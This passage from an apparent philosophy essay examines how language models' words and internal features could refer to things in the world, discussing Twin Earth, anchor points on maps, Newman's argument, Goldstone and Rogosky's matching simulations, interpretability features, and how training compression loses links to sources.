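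In the twin case, the chain supplies what the structure lacks, but only because each model learned from just one planet. Suppose engineers train one model on the writings of both. Every sentence now appears twice, so the patterns stay the same, and the model has one way of representing water. The structure fits both liquids, and the chains lead back to both. Someone could say that "water" refers to either liquid, or that it refers to neither until the model is talking to people on one of the planets. Structure and chains together do not settle which answer is right.

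### Anchors on a map

Most things have fewer doubles than water has in Putnam's story, so a few connections to the world might settle what many of a model's representations refer to. Anchors, which are matched to things independently of structure, could supply these connections. Suppose a model's distances are accurate when converted to kilometres, and that chains of use connect "Arden" and "Dorn" with the two towns at the ends of the 70 km road. The model also has a vector for Fenby, a village 65 km from Arden and 75 km from Dorn.

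The points 65 km from Arden form one circle, and the points 75 km from Dorn form another. The circles cross at two points, 60 km north and 60 km south of the road. Adding Bray and Colne as anchors would not help, because every point on the road is equally far from both candidates. But suppose another anchor, a hamlet called Garth, lies 20 km north of the road on the line between the two candidates. Garth is 40 km from the northern point and 80 km from the southern one, so Fenby's distance from Garth is enough to locate it. The same reasoning works for any other place, so three anchors that are not in a line fix the whole of a flat map.

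Colour space has three dimensions, one for lightness and two for hue and strength of colour. A colour's distances from three anchors narrow its position to two points, which are mirror images across the plane through the anchors. Its distance from a fourth anchor off that plane determines which point is correct. Black, white, red and blue would work as anchors, but black, white and two greys would not, because they lie in a line.

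In general, a space with n dimensions needs n + 1 suitable anchors. A model's vectors may have thousands of dimensions, though the vectors that matter for a given subject may vary in far fewer. Søgaard similarly argues that if the embedding spaces of two languages had exactly the same shape, a small set of translation pairs would be enough to align them perfectly, just as a computer vision program can line up two sets of points from the same object.

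Errors make the choice of anchors more important. If Garth were only 1 km north of the road, it would be 59 km from one candidate and 61 km from the other, and an error of little more than a kilometre could put Fenby on the wrong side. Anchors that are nearly in a line are therefore much less useful than the same number of anchors spread out.

Anchors and a known relation can pick out a thing that nobody has yet observed. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He started from bodies that already had names and a law of gravity he understood.

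### What anchors leave open

The reasoning about Fenby assumes that the relation in the world is distance in kilometres. Without that assumption, the anchors do much less to fix what the other names refer to. Suppose there is another village, Holt, elsewhere on the map. "Swapped distance" is ordinary distance with Fenby and Holt exchanged, so the swapped distance from Arden to Holt is the ordinary distance from Arden to Fenby. Among Arden, Dorn and Garth, swapped distance and ordinary distance are the same. But if the relation is swapped distance, the model's vectors fit the world perfectly only when "Fenby" refers to Holt and "Holt" to Fenby.

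This is Newman's argument again, applied to whatever has no anchor. If three of 50 cities are anchored and any relation will do, the other 47 can still be matched in 47! ways, or about 2.6 × 10⁵⁹. If the relation is distance in kilometres, only one way remains, provided the distances are accurate and the anchors are not in a line. When any relation will do, adding anchors reduces the number of possible matchings but doesn't help match the cities that are still unanchored, unless only one is left.

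Something must therefore fix which relation is meant, as well as which things it relates. Chains of use seem able to do this, since "kilometre" has a history of use just as "Arden" does. When a chatbot writes that Fenby is 65 km from Arden, a chain theorist can say that every word in the sentence inherits its meaning from earlier uses.

But the distance between two vectors is not a word, and no one has used it to describe roads, so it has no chain of reference of its own that leads back to them. A researcher can connect it with kilometres by comparing the two, and the model's own processing might connect them if it used those distances to answer questions about travel. Lewis might say that distance is a more natural relation than swapped distance, and that this is enough to connect them. In each case, something other than the words' chains of reference connects the model's structure to the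 world.

### How far a few links go

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, measured how much a single outside link can add to structure. They wanted to explain how two people can have matching concepts of, for example, mushrooms when they know different things about them. Their simulations represented each person's concepts as a set of points. They placed the first set at random on a square and made the second by copying the first and shifting each point slightly.

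Their program received only the distances between points in the same set. For every pair of points, one from each set, it kept a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they were to match. All the scores began near 0.5. A pair's score rose if its two points had similar distances to other points that already seemed to match, and fell if either point also had a strong match with a different point. After 4,000 rounds, the program accepted every pair with a score above 0.55. The table shows how often it matched the two sets perfectly.

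| Points in each set | Size of the shifts | Perfect matches | Expected from random one-to-one matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3% | Under 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 92% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 17% | Less than one in a trillion |

With small shifts, larger sets were easier to match, because each point had more distances to distinguish it from the others. With shifts of 0.6%, the program usually failed to match all 15 points, and on average it found 31% of the individual matches. The researchers then gave it one correct match by starting that pair's score at 1. If this had helped only that pair, the average would have risen to at most 35.6%, which is (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15. The average rose much more than that, so the correct match also helped the program find others, and this extra benefit generally grew with the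 size of the sets.

In another test, with ten points, the program could also compare the points' absolute positions, which stood for outside information such as how large or bright a thing looks. Distances alone worked better than positions alone, but weighting both equally worked best, even though the total weight was the same. Goldstone and Rogosky's shorter account of the simulations, *The Role of Roles in Translating Across Conceptual Systems*, compares this combination with two-factor theories in philosophy, in which a concept's meaning depends on both its role among other concepts and its connection to the world.

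The result about a single link is good evidence that structure makes each anchor more useful. The percentages are harder to apply to language models. Shifts of 0.6% are tiny compared with the mismatch between newspaper text and a map. But such small shifts hardly change the distances, so the program itself probably caused many of the failures. Language models also have far more than 15 concepts, which should help.

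Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge a limitation that matters more here. Their program matches one person's concepts with another's, but does not connect either person's concepts with actual mushrooms. The researchers also decided that distances in one set corresponded to distances in the other in the simulations, so the program never had to rule out a swapped distance.

### From the word to the feature

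Chains of reference connect words with things, but people who ask whether a model represents the world are often asking about its internal states. A feature is a pattern in those states, usually a direction in the embedding space, that becomes active when the text has a certain subject or form. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes how researchers extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that artificially activating one could make the model write about the corresponding concept. Suppose that one feature becomes active whenever a text is about Paris. If the word "Paris" refers to the city, the feature may seem to represent the city too.

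There is a reasonable case for this. A person who has only read about Paris also has an internal state that stores what they read. It is natural to say that this state is about Paris, even though only the word connects it with the city. The model's feature formed in a similar way, because writers used "Paris" for the city and training adjusted the model to their sentences. The case is stronger if the feature also responds to "the French capital" and "the city on the Seine" in several languages. These expressions share no word that would explain the response, but they all refer to the same place.

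But the chain from the city to the feature passes through the word "Paris", so the feature could represent either the city or the word. Some features may well represent words, since a model has to encode that "Paris" has five letters and rhymes with "Harris". Both kinds of feature would have formed from the same text by the same people, so their history doesn't distinguish them. The chain also doesn't determine which feature should inherit the reference when several are active at once, perhaps one for cities, one for France and one for capital letters.

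Tokens cause a similar difficulty. Many are only fragments of words, so they may not be the kind of thing that has a causal history in a language. Søgaard takes this point from Baggio and Murphy.

Some features have no word to inherit from. Kelly mentions one for the second item in a list and another for statements that contradict an earlier claim. If these features represent anything, they do so because of what they respond to and how the model uses them. It would be odd if features for cities worked completely differently.

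Søgaard's bad models are a better objection to the claim about internal states than to the claim about words. The model that has learned only about capital letters and full stops has the same chain of reference to Paris as any other model, but it has no feature for Paris. So a chain cannot be enough to give a model's internal states content, even if it is enough for the words in its output.

How the model uses a feature could settle whether the feature is about the word "Paris" or the city, which the feature's history leaves open. Researchers could suppress the feature and see what changes. It would seem to be about the word if the model could no longer spell "Paris" but still gave good directions to the Louvre, and about the city if the model could spell the name but no longer identify which country the Louvre is in. This is close to the requirement that processing must use a structure,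 except that the chain of reference now helps explain why the city is Paris and not its duplicate on Twin Earth. It is probably the most promising way to combine inherited structure with chains of reference, but it makes a feature's content depend on experiments that researchers would have to run separately for each feature.

### What compression loses

Another reason to doubt that chains reach inside a model is that training may not preserve them. Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that training compresses text by keeping what recurs. The model therefore keeps patterns of wording and argument but loses the link between a particular claim and the experiment or document that supports it, because that link doesn't recur. When a model writes "Smith (2019) shows", it relies on having learned what citations look like and where they usually appear. It has not read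 Smith's paper and judged what it supports, as a careful scholar would have done before citing it. Kelly concludes that making models larger will make their citations more convincing without restoring the link.

Kelly explicitly says that the argument is compatible with a model's internal states being about things in the world, so this doesn't necessarily break the chain of reference as well. The two kinds of link have different requirements. Someone can use the name "Peano" to refer to Peano long after forgetting where they first read it, but a reader who wants to check a claim about what Peano proved needs to know where the claim came from.

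The argument also seems too strong as a claim about what models can store. If a thousand articles cite the same paper for the same finding, the pairing of paper and finding recurs, and a model can learn it. Kelly could answer that the model still has not followed the evidence from the paper to the claim, but that would also be true of a model that had memorised the paper word for word. The objection would then be about how the model arrives at its claims, not about what compression loses.

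Lost links can still matter for reference when a model has confused two things, such as the two chemists called Anna Weber. A historian who noticed a contradiction could go back to the reports, see which laboratory each came from and separate the two women. A model that has kept only the combined pattern cannot do this from memory, and its structure may not show that there were ever two people. Kelly notes that engineers can restore a model's links to sources by adding a system that retrieves documents. The model could then separate the chemists as the historian does, using information in the original reports that its compressed structure no longer contains.
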